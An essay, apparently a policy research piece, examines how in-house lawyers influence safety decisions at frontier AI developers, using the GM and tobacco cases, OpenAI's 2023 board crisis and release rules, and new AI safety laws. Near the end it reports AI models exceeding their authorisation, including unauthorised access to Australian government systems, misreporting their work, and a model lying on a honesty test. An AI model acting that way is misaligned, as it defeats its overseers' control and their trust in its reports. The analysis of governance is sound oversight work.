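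But GM's lawyers also pressed the engineers to act faster. The U.S. Department of Justice records that in July 2011 they took "the unusual step" of arranging a meeting with the group that investigated defects. The lawyer responsible for airbag claims called another meeting in March 2012, because the investigator had done little in more than six months. In May a second lawyer asked a vice-president to speed up the investigation. That July a newly hired lawyer asked why GM hadn't recalled the car. Colleagues replied that the engineers were still looking for a solution, and the new lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could.

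None of these lawyers appears to have told the general counsel, Michael Millikin. Millikin (2014), in *Testimony of Michael P. Millikin*, told the Senate that he first learned of the defect in the first week of February 2014, about three years after some of his staff connected the switch to the airbags. He said lawyers who "didn't do their jobs" had left the company. He also ordered that any case involving a death or serious injury be brought to him before settlement or trial, for a review focused on unresolved engineering problems. The order suggests his lawyers had been settling such cases without him.

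Millikin had an obvious interest in saying he hadn't known. According to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*, GM said Valukas had confirmed that Millikin didn't know. But Valukas wasn't fully independent. Insurance Journal (2014) described his firm as GM's outside counsel, and prosecutors later addressed their agreement with GM to him as the company's lawyer. The Center for Auto Safety accused him of constructing "a corporate defense against criminal charges" in *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014). Valukas's account of what the most senior people knew therefore deserves more caution than the facts GM admitted to prosecutors.

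Some lawyers thought Valukas had been too hard on GM's legal department. An article in ACC Docket, the magazine of an association for in-house lawyers, argued that a pattern of claims looks obvious only in hindsight. A carmaker receives claims about many components, and claims about some of them will rise for several years by chance. Valukas hadn't shown how many ignition claims GM should have expected, so he couldn't show that its lawyers had missed a real trend. The article also argued that outside counsel warn of punitive damages so often that in-house lawyers learn to discount the warnings. These are fair points about the early years, but they don't explain what happened after 2011, when the lawyers had already noticed the problem and were worried enough to call meetings about it.

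A review on the legal ethics site Jotwell concluded that GM's lawyers weren't helping with a cover-up. The case is therefore weak evidence that lawyers suppress safety information, but strong evidence that they can learn of a deadly flaw, manage the lawsuits competently, and leave the decision to somebody else. The same could easily happen at an AI company, because its lawyers also advise technical staff who understand the product better than they do. The main difference is that crashes kept producing claims, which forced GM's lawyers to look at the switch, whereas a pandemic might come without any earlier claims.

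### Deciding what counts as compliance

GM's story also shows how a company can influence what the law requires of it. American carmakers must tell the regulator about any safety-related defect, but someone has to decide which defects qualify. In 2005, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, GM staff met the regulator to argue that a fault causing a car to stall isn't necessarily a safety defect. The regulator agreed. A GM manager then kept the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers to avoid the regulator's attention. He wasn't a lawyer, and the prosecutors didn't say whether lawyers attended the meetings.

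A carmaker had five working days to report a defect after determining that it was related to safety, so GM could also delay the deadline by delaying that determination. GM staff kept the switch outside the normal recall process while they worked out how to present and explain the problem.

Under an AI company's safety framework, the company usually decides for itself whether a model has a dangerous capability. Company lawyers who wanted to delay the safeguards promised for such a model could advise calling the test results inconclusive and running more tests. Laws such as California's SB 53 leave much of the content of these frameworks to the companies. If several developers adopt the same narrow definition of a dangerous capability, a regulator with few experts of its own may come to accept it as normal practice.

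### When cautious wording is honest

Defenders of company lawyers reply that weaker wording is often more truthful. If a researcher writes that a model is safe, and a lawyer changes this to "our tests found no dangerous capability", the result is a weaker assurance but a more accurate description of the evidence. A developer that promises never to release a dangerous model can't be sure of keeping that promise, and the public may be better off with a narrower one that the company can keep. Scott Appleton, a scientist at Brown and Williamson, made a similar argument in the Minnesota case. According to the Minnesota Daily, he testified that he saw nothing inappropriate in lawyers advising scientists on their reports, especially if the lawyers found them ambiguous.

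Tobacco companies also used cautious language to mislead people, so a hedge can be literally true and still dishonest. Gehan recorded that in 1979 P.N. Lee of BAT criticised an industry pamphlet for readily accepting evidence that other factors caused smokers' diseases while demanding much stricter proof against smoking. His criticism suggests a useful test of honest caution, which is whether it applies the same standard to favourable and unfavourable claims. A lawyer who softens "the model gave usable instructions for making a toxin" should also question "our safeguards are effective".

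### Why scandals can't show how often it happens

The tobacco and GM cases are also a selected sample. The European Environment Agency points out that lawsuits released millions of internal tobacco documents, and that outsiders have no such access to most other industries. If a lawyer persuades a company to run a test and fix the problems it finds, there may be no lawsuit and no reason for anyone to publish the emails. Most people would not know that GM's lawyers called meetings with the engineers if the cars had not killed people and prosecutors had not investigated.

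Looking only at scandals can miss misconduct as well as good legal advice, because a company that successfully conceals a danger also avoids a scandal. The law firm Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani describes a case about studies designed to cast doubt on whether one type of asbestos causes cancer. The court found that in-house counsel had been significantly involved before publication, though none of the articles disclosed it. Without the lawsuit, readers would have had little reason to suspect a lawyer's involvement. Outsiders can't tell how common this is at AI companies without knowing how many proposed safety tests lawyers discourage and how many they encourage, and no frontier developer appears to publish either number.

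## The view that lawyers' influence depends on whom they answer to

The tobacco lawyers who restricted research worked for executives who also wanted less of it. This fits a different view of company lawyers, that they have little agenda of their own and mostly help the people who hire, pay and dismiss them achieve their aims. On this view, the same counsel at a frontier developer would help write a strict safety framework that is hard to evade or one worded so that the company can ignore it, depending on which the chief executive wanted.

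This view is compatible with lawyers acting in good faith. The American Bar Association's model rules ordinarily require a company lawyer to accept the company's decisions, even unwise ones, unless a decision triggers the duty to report serious wrongdoing.

### Cops, counsel and entrepreneurs

Nelson and Nielsen, in *Cops, Counsel, and Entrepreneurs* (2000), drew on interviews from the 1990s with 42 in-house lawyers at 22 large American corporations. At one of these companies, a financial business they called Alphacorp, they also interviewed 12 people who didn't practise law. They sorted the lawyers into three roles.

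| Role | What the lawyer described in the interview | Share of lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Cop | Gave only legal advice, actively policed the business, and didn't promote the legal department to managers | 17% |
| Entrepreneur | Gave non-legal advice on business decisions, and promoted the legal department to managers | 33% |
| Counsel | Anything that didn't clearly fit the other two descriptions | 50% |

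These percentages are rough, and the figure for counsel is high partly because it was the default category. Nelson and Nielsen chose only about a third of the 42 lawyers at random. Most of the 42 worked in finance, and most either ran a legal department or belonged to top management. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many lawyers at an AI company today act as cops.

The interviews are more useful for showing how managers influence legal advice. At Alphacorp, managers often influenced it by choosing the lawyer. One used a "hard-line" lawyer for a difficult negotiation and a gentler one for a friendly renewal. Another wanted to set up a subsidiary that could behave more aggressively than its wholesome parent company. Lawyers had earlier advised that this wasn't possible, so he went to a lawyer known for creative solutions, who found a way. A product manager at an AI company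 who wants to skip an outside test may likewise need only one lawyer who thinks the contract allows it.

Many lawyers adjusted their advice without a manager having to ask. Thirteen of the 42 admitted that promoting their department affected the advice they gave, and one said that at his company "it's a no-no to say no". Almost all could imagine going over a manager's head to stop a deal, but few could remember doing so, perhaps partly because serious wrongdoing is rare in day-to-day business.

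Senior lawyers had more power but don't seem to have used it differently. Ten of the 11 in top management said they made the final decision on whether to take a legal risk, compared with 35% of the others. Yet cops were no more common among these 11 than in the whole sample. The numbers are small, but they suggest that promoting a general counsel to top management won't by itself make the company more cautious. This matters more now than in the 1990s because in-house lawyers' power and prestige have kept growing, according to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The In-House Counsel Movement*.

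One story from Alphacorp complicates the view. An executive thought the company should tell another firm that it was negotiating with someone else, but the president of his subsidiary refused. The executive went to a company lawyer, who included the point in a memo, and Alphacorp eventually disclosed the talks. The lawyer made someone else more effective, as the view predicts, but helped the executive against his superior. A safety researcher overruled by a vice-president could use company counsel in the same way. Lawyers' temperaments also seem to matter, since at least two cops at Alphacorp worked under an entrepreneurial boss.

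### The letter of November 2023

The clearest case at an AI company began on Friday 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Fortune (2024) reported that Helen Toner, one of the directors, later accused him of repeated dishonesty. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors holding out reversed the decision and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

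Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Threatened Exodus Would Upend Legal Team Operation* (2023) reported that dozens of OpenAI's lawyers signed the staff letter threatening to leave the company, including the general counsel, Che Chang, and his predecessor, Jason Kwon. A company's lawyers ultimately take their instructions through its board, and at OpenAI a nonprofit board controlled the business. Chang had praised that structure in a speech the month before.

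Their defenders can say the lawyers' client was OpenAI, not its directors, and that little of OpenAI would have remained if nearly everyone had left. The letter called the board's resignation the "most stabilising path forward", according to Silicon Republic. Altman testified in May 2026 that he had watched years of his work "about to be destroyed", Quartz (2026) reported, though he is not a neutral witness. Lawyers can also quit like other employees, and openly telling a board that it is ruining the company may be better than saying nothing.

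The lawyers also agreed with colleagues in different positions. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the signatories included Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, a director who had reportedly helped remove Altman.

Critics can point to the lawyers' personal interests. Fortune (2023) reported that a sale of employees' shares was under way that would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Any lawyer with shares to sell stood to lose money if the company collapsed. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and a company lawyer who threatens to leave for Microsoft is badly placed to advise the board on how to deal with it.

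The directors may have had trouble getting neutral legal advice even before the letter. Fortune (2023) reported that on Saturday night, a day after the board fired Altman, Kwon told staff in a memo that OpenAI was "optimistic" Altman would return. Kwon no longer ran the legal department, and he may simply have been describing the negotiations accurately. But the directors needed advice that weekend on whether they could keep Altman out, and by Monday the general counsel had publicly called for them to resign.

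Toner has since made a more serious claim. According to Asia Business Daily's *Former OpenAI Director*, she said an OpenAI lawyer told the directors that they would be breaching their duties if the company collapsed, and that it would be illegal for them not to resign immediately. The article doesn't name the lawyer, and Toner was on the losing side of the dispute, so her account should be treated with some caution. If her account is accurate, the lawyer probably overstated the law, because a company's collapse doesn't prove that its directors breached their duties, and directors can usually respond to a crisis without resigning.

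The warning also assumed that the client wanted OpenAI to survive, which was the point in dispute. Sutskever later testified that executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would go against its mission, and that Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed with her answer, and many people would find it alarming. But a nonprofit with a safety mission can, at least in principle, prefer closing its business to running it dangerously. The board has to make that choice, and a lawyer who presents the company's survival as a legal requirement takes it away from the board.

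Still, the letter is fairly weak evidence about lawyers. About 97% of all employees signed it, so the lawyers probably signed for much the same reasons as the engineers. The lawyers' behaviour would have been stronger evidence if they had stayed neutral because they advised the board, or if they had organised the revolt.

The episode casts doubt on the simplest version of the view, in which lawyers follow whoever has formal authority over them. The board had that authority and on Sunday appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, but the lawyers backed Altman, who returned five days after his dismissal. They may really have answered to the person they expected to win, but that explanation makes the view almost impossible to disprove, because anyone can pick out the lawyers' real boss after seeing what they did. A fair test would require saying beforehand who controls the lawyers'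 pay, assignments and jobs.

### Making counsel more independent

If lawyers serve the people they depend on, a company that wants more independent advice can change whom they depend on. The most modest reform is to give the general counsel a direct line to the board, which might mean meeting regularly with the independent directors without the chief executive, or reporting to the board instead of an executive. The directors would then hear about a dispute over a safety test early, without the lawyer having to make a dramatic complaint.

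The reporting lines that OpenAI and Anthropic have made public run through executives, though either company's directors may also meet the general counsel privately.

A direct line to the general counsel wouldn't have helped OpenAI's directors much in November 2023, because the general counsel wanted them to resign. They needed a lawyer whose only client was the nonprofit or its board, and who could tell them whether staying on was really illegal. A board committee that oversees safety could hire its own lawyer for the same reason. So could Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which might one day disagree with management about the trust's powers. The public reporting lines don't show who would advise the trustees in such a dispute.

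The independence of separate counsel depends on how they are chosen and paid. OpenAI paid at least $579,200 to Goodwin Procter, Kwon and Chang's former law firm, in the 2018 and 2019 fiscal years, according to tax filings examined by Bloomberg Law. The firm also advised OpenAI on fundraising. Its advice may have been excellent, but a nonprofit board in a dispute with management would do better to choose a firm without those ties.

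A company could also require the board to approve the general counsel's dismissal. The existing duty to alert the board to a retaliatory firing applies only after the lawyer has been fired. An approval rule would let the directors intervene before then, and it would cover disagreements over risks that don't involve breaking the law. The public reporting lines don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic has such a rule.

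Alphacorp's managers got around awkward lawyers without firing anyone, by taking their questions to someone else. A chief executive can similarly leave a general counsel out of meetings. Protecting the general counsel's job also does little for a product lawyer several levels below, whose reputation may depend on the launch team. One general counsel told Nelson and Nielsen that he might resign if the company made his lawyers report to business managers. A rule against that arrangement, combined with a rule that managers can't choose their own lawyer for safety questions, might do more than protecting the general counsel's job.

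Independence can also leave lawyers less informed. One lawyer in a centralised department complained of having to "hunt down and chase and spy on" executives. Lawyers who work inside a business unit learn about problems earlier, but they are under more pressure to agree with the people around them. AI companies may be able to reduce this trade-off, since code-reading agents like those at Anthropic could alert lawyers to a launch early without the lawyers having to join the launch team.

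None of these reforms makes lawyers committed to safety. A general counsel who answers only to the board will serve the board's goals, even if the main one is revenue.

### The same lawyers under new leaders

Suppose a frontier developer replaces a cautious chief executive with a reckless one and keeps all its lawyers. If company lawyers generally strengthen safety commitments, these lawyers should resist the new chief executive's riskier plans. If they generally weaken commitments, they should have been softening promises under the cautious chief executive too. If they mostly serve whoever they answer to, they should start giving different advice.

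Some of the interviews suggest that lawyers adapt in this way. Nelson and Nielsen compared in-house lawyers to star athletes who commit to a new team as soon as they join it. An employment lawyer at Alphacorp, who had come from a public interest organisation, said she was still very independent but admitted her values had changed somewhat. But Nelson and Nielsen had no direct data on change over time, and people's values also change for reasons unrelated to their employer.

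Companies can also change the legal advice they get by changing which lawyers have influence. A general counsel at another company described an older colleague, Bill, who had acted as the company's conscience in its early years. Bill often played devil's advocate, which made him unpopular, and the executives never considered him for corporate secretary, although he was the natural choice. The more entrepreneurial general counsel rose instead, though neither man seems to have changed his style. A fair test would therefore follow only lawyers who stayed in similar roles, and even they might have stayed because they were the most willing to adapt.

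This view is hard to test at OpenAI, even though Kwon and Chang stayed while the board changed almost completely. Of the four directors who had removed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo remained, according to Fortune. But Altman came back, so the lawyers worked for the same chief executive before and after. OpenAI also faced more lawsuits and hired many more lawyers in the following years, and either change alone could have affected the legal advice.

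Anthropic's planned share sale may be a better test, because it will bring in new owners while the company's senior lawyers, Brian Israel and Elena Leichty, have been there for some time. The view would gain support if the same lawyers started to recommend vaguer safety commitments after the sale. A vaguer policy alone wouldn't support it, since executives might have overruled them. New shareholders may also change the lawyers' incentives less than they would at an ordinary company, because the trustees have the power to elect most of the directors.

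## Whether lawyers decide if a model is released

Under OpenAI's written rules, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, and company lawyers have no vote. Lawyers could still have a lot of influence if they decide which models the rules cover and whether staff have followed them. One former executive has testified that Sam Altman wrongly told her the lawyers had excused a model from safety review. If she is right, an incorrect report of the lawyers' opinion can affect a release.

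### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

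Before a launch that the framework covers, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the test results and safeguards. The group can recommend the launch, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and suggest better ones. The chief executive or their designee then makes the final decision. They can reject the group's recommendation or decide without its participation, and OpenAI states that the group can't "filibuster".

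The chief executive or the designee also appoints the group's chair and members. Members serve one-year terms, and one who objects too often may not be reappointed. The safety experts are in much the same position as a general counsel, because they advise an executive who can ignore or replace them.

OpenAI's board has more formal power. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the company doesn't require the board's approval before a launch. Directors who find out afterwards can have the company withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but they can't undo what users have already done with it.

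At least one lawyer has served in this structure, though not as company counsel. When OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee would become an independent board committee, its members included Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. As a director, she could vote on decisions instead of only advising on them. She would also be better placed than most directors to notice when a company lawyer had answered only part of a question.

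These rules may be changing. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026) that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. But the same two bodies appear in OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release. The results "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so that step seems optional.

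### What OpenAI's lawyers control

Lawyers have a named role in a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations under California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. The legal department decides which updates the framework needs and oversees them. The general counsel is one of several senior people who may propose an update. OpenAI also promises continuing legal and compliance reviews to make sure its risk management follows the framework. The framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on release decisions.

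| Decision | Who makes it | Named role for company lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to recommend a launch | Safety Advisory Group | None |
| Whether to launch | Chief executive or a designee | None |
| Whether to reverse the decision | Board | None |
| Which updates the Frontier Governance Framework needs | Legal department | Oversees the process |

The Frontier Governance Framework includes smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework. It covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 200 people would meet only the first definition. Lawyers who interpret the Frontier Governance Framework may therefore advise on a risk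 that the safety team has treated as too small for its own rules.

A lawyer would still find it hard to stop a launch using this framework. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the company itself weighs all the evidence and judges what is acceptable. A lawyer who thinks the scientists have underestimated a model's knowledge of virology will probably, and perhaps rightly, lose that argument.

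A lawyer would have a stronger case if the company had skipped a step. OpenAI has to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and when that reasoning might stop holding. If nobody has written this justification, or it describes tests that nobody ran, counsel can tell the chief executive that the launch would break a framework the company published to comply with the law. An executive could still argue, because the justification should draw on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and on outside experts only "as available and appropriate".

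OpenAI says in the framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. As long as the company keeps doing this, an inconclusive result is a reason to add safeguards, so it is harder to delay them by calling a worrying test result inconclusive. But OpenAI gives this as an example of its caution and doesn't promise to do it every time.

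Lawyers might also become involved if OpenAI wanted to lower its standards in response to a competitor. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. A lawyer would almost certainly review the public statement before its release, because a false claim to be safer than a competitor could lead to a lawsuit, but someone else would probably have judged the risk by then.

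Lawyers may have the most influence earlier, when the company decides whether a model needs a review at all. A completely new model obviously does, but it's less obvious for a cheaper version of an existing model, or for an old model that can now use a web browser. The answer depends partly on what the model can do, which is a question for engineers, and partly on what the company's rules mean, which executives are used to asking lawyers about. If the company decides that no review is necessary, the Safety Advisory Group may never see the model, and the directors may not hear that anyone asked.

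### Murati's testimony about legal clearance

Mira Murati testified that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Sam Altman once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. The board, presumably the Deployment Safety Board, reviewed models before release. Murati was testifying in a video deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and the court in Oakland played the video in May 2026. Asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, which relays a report by The Verge.

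Murati was under oath, which makes her account more reliable than an anonymous leak. She now runs her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, so she could benefit if OpenAI's reputation suffered. But her testimony wasn't uniformly hostile. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 because she feared that the company would fall apart. She also described a wider problem, that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". That pattern makes the story about the lawyers more plausible, but it could also have made her quicker to assume that he was lying when he had only misunderstood.

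When Altman took the stand, Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati and other former colleagues to attack his credibility. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," Altman said, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. This answered the general accusation but didn't explain what he had told Murati about OpenAI's lawyers.

The verdict doesn't show whether Murati's account was accurate either, because OpenAI won without the jury having to decide that. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge then dismissed the case.

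A more innocent explanation is that Altman misunderstood a lawyer. A lawyer who says that a model doesn't need a review might mean that no law requires one, that no contract requires one, or that the safety board's own rules don't cover the model. Only the last would excuse the company from following its own process, but an executive in a hurry could hear the first and repeat it as the last. Murati's answer suggests that she didn't think the legal team had cleared the model, but she couldn't know what Altman believed when he made the claim.

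In either case, the claim would have used the legal department's authority to support a decision the department hadn't made. A technology chief can argue with a chief executive about whether a model is dangerous, and may well know more about it. She is much less likely to dispute a legal conclusion. She is also used to not seeing the reasoning behind legal advice, because companies keep it confidential. But confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold the advice from her, since a company can normally share it with employees who need it for their work without losing attorney-client privilege. The executive responsible for the technology would almost certainly be one of those employees.

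The easiest way to check a claim about a lawyer's advice is to ask the lawyer. It also helps to ask what the lawyer knew about the model. For example, an executive might tell counsel that a model is only a faster version of the last one, and counsel might reasonably advise that the existing review still applies. If the new model can also break into computer networks, the lawyer reasoned correctly from a false description. An engineer who sees that description will probably notice the mistake at once, but can't catch it from the lawyer's conclusion alone.

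OpenAI's present rules make it easier to check a claim about safety approval than a claim about legal approval. Employees can request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. The decision rules include no similar right to see legal advice. OpenAI could fill this gap by requiring lawyers to put in writing any opinion that a model doesn't need review, with their names and the facts they relied on, and by sending a copy to the chair of the Safety Advisory Group. Lawyers might hedge more in writing than in conversation, and the memo would take some time, but OpenAI can probably wait a day for it before skipping a safety review.

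The episode fits none of the usual views of company lawyers well. If Murati is right, the legal team hadn't cleared the model, so her testimony doesn't show lawyers either weakening or strengthening safety. The closest fit is the view that lawyers serve the people they answer to, but here the chief executive would have used the lawyers' authority without their help. An executive can use even a legal department with a good record to justify a bad decision if nobody checks what the lawyers advised.

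### Approvals that weren't given

An executive can misreport a safety committee's approval as well as a lawyer's. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that in winter 2022 Altman assured OpenAI's directors that a safety committee the company ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one.

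This is close to what Murati described, except that the supposed approval came from safety reviewers. It suggests that keeping lawyers out of release decisions wouldn't solve the problem, since an executive could cite another authority that the listener doesn't check. Toner later helped remove Altman, so her account needs the same caution as Murati's. But a committee's approvals are easier to verify than a conversation if the committee keeps minutes and the directors can read them.

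The same article reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's review or approval, and that Altman didn't tell the board. The account doesn't mention any lawyer's involvement, real or supposed. Executives can skip a review without a legal excuse if nobody asks them for one.

Lawyers could have helped prevent the Indian test well before it started. When two companies share a model, their contract can bar either from giving it to users until a joint committee agrees, and can set a penalty for releasing it early. It could also require each company to notify the other's directors of any breach, so that the directors didn't have to rely on one chief executive to tell them. Company lawyers could have done less at the time of the launch, because OpenAI's lawyers couldn't give orders to Microsoft's engineers and Microsoft's lawyers represented Microsoft.

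Directors can't reverse a launch they haven't heard about. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified, according to The Standard, that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for Elon Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness in his lawsuit. But other directors could confirm or deny her claim that the board wasn't told.

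OpenAI said in 2024 that its leadership would brief the Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee therefore relies for information on the same executives whose decisions it is supposed to check. A general counsel could give the directors a second source by sending them a list of planned launches that shows which models have gone through review. The lawyer wouldn't need to understand the test results to do this, and the list would be most useful for models that someone had decided weren't major releases.

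### Models that companies held back

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*. The model fell short on staying within what it was authorised to do and on how it reported its work to users.

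Jain's reason was technical, but the first flaw is also a legal problem. If a model enters computer systems without authorisation, the owners may sue, and in many countries prosecutors may investigate. KBC also reported that OpenAI's models had accessed Australian government websites and systems without authorisation in June, which the public didn't learn until September. A company lawyer who wanted to delay the new model could therefore have cited a recent, embarrassing example.

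OpenAI's safety team could easily have decided on the delay without lawyers, since a model that ignores its limits is exactly what such a team looks for. But if lawyers had pressed for the delay, OpenAI would have had good reasons to leave them out of the announcement. Mentioning them could put the confidentiality of their advice at risk, and it would suggest that the company feared being sued. Such announcements are therefore weak evidence about what lawyers did, even when they describe the model accurately.

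Anthropic has also held models back. Earlier in 2026 it said its Mythos model was too good at finding dormant software bugs to release to the public, but it released a version several months later. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in starting to train the next model, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reported. The company had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said the extra time had let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

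One sentence in Amodei's announcement looks like a lawyer's work. He said the delay was not due to any safety or security incident, "or a credible concern that such an incident had occurred". Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market earlier that month, so a false denial could have misled investors and broken securities law. Its lawyers very probably checked that sentence, but the wording doesn't show whether they had any part in the delay itself.

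Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has gained some power to check management's account of the risks. In April 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy so that the trustees can request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. The company must also brief the trustees regularly. These powers don't let the trustees stop a particular release, but they make it harder for an executive to misreport the reviewers' findings. The trustees could benefit from a similar check on legal advice, such as the right to ask company counsel directly whether the company had skipped a required step for a model.

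A delay in only one country would be better evidence that lawyers had influenced a release. A model that can help someone make a nerve agent is about as dangerous in Europe as in the United States, but the rules are different. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is the provider of its most capable models in the European Union, and the subsidiary's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. If OpenAI launched a model in the United States and held it back in Europe, legal advice would be a likely reason, though the company might also need more time to test the model in other languages.

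*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back" when something looks wrong. Company lawyers have much more influence when developers are required to hold a model back. If waiting is voluntary, a lawyer's opinion competes with those of the scientists, the sales team and everyone else involved in the decision. If the law forbids the release, a chief executive who goes ahead is breaking it, and the lawyer may have a professional duty to tell the board.

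## Whether legal liability makes safety frameworks firmer or vaguer

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publishing plans for managing severe AI risks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. New laws have since given some of these plans legal force, which should give company lawyers more influence over them. But to avoid fines for broken promises, lawyers can either make sure the company keeps its promises or advise it to promise less.

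### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

A company that misdescribes its safety practices to customers may be deceiving them under American consumer protection law, even though that law doesn't require it to publish a safety framework. If a developer advertises that it tests every model for help with biological weapons but skipped the last two, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could call the claim deceptive. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that Florida's attorney general has already sued OpenAI for deceptive practices. Courts tend to dismiss loose boasts such as "we take safety seriously" as opinion, so a vague promise is legally safer than an exact one.

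California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It also bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. A developer can change its framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically requires a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

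California had considered a tougher bill on frontier models, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and then convened a group of experts to propose a policy (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Anthropic (2025) endorsed the resulting bill before it passed.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress turn both laws, along with Illinois' SB 315, into a federal framework, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

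In Europe, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must write a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models, and send both to the EU's AI Office. The public may get only a summary. The code is a way to meet duties under the EU's AI Act, which apply to developers of such models whether or not they sign. The fines also come from the Act.

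| Law | What the company must publish | What counts as a breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer protection law | Nothing | A deceptive claim to customers | Varies by state; $2,500 per violation in California |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Breaking the framework, misleading people about it, or failing to publish or report | $1 million per violation |
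| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework | Breaking the framework, or failing to publish or report | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | Failing to meet the Act's duties on serious risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European penalty is by far the largest for a big company. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly close to $20 billion a year in spring 2026 (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). A 3% fine on that would be about $600 million, while SB 53's maximum for one violation is $1 million.

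### Keeping promises or promising less

Supporters of these laws expect liability to make companies keep their promises. Anthropic, for example, wrote shortly before SB 53 took effect that the law ensures companies can't quietly abandon their commitments "once models get more capable, or as competition intensifies".

Sceptics expect legal liability to make companies promise less. If a framework promises two weeks of outside testing before each release, and the delay costs $30 million in sales, a $1 million fine won't persuade an executive who cares only about money to keep that promise. But deleting the promise from the next version costs almost nothing, so even a small fine is a good reason to delete it. SB 53's penalties may therefore lead companies to change the wording of their frameworks without changing expensive decisions about their models.

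xAI's framework shows why a lawyer might dislike exact promises. In August 2025 the company wrote that it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, so the company risked only criticism, but the exact number let outsiders spot the problem almost immediately.

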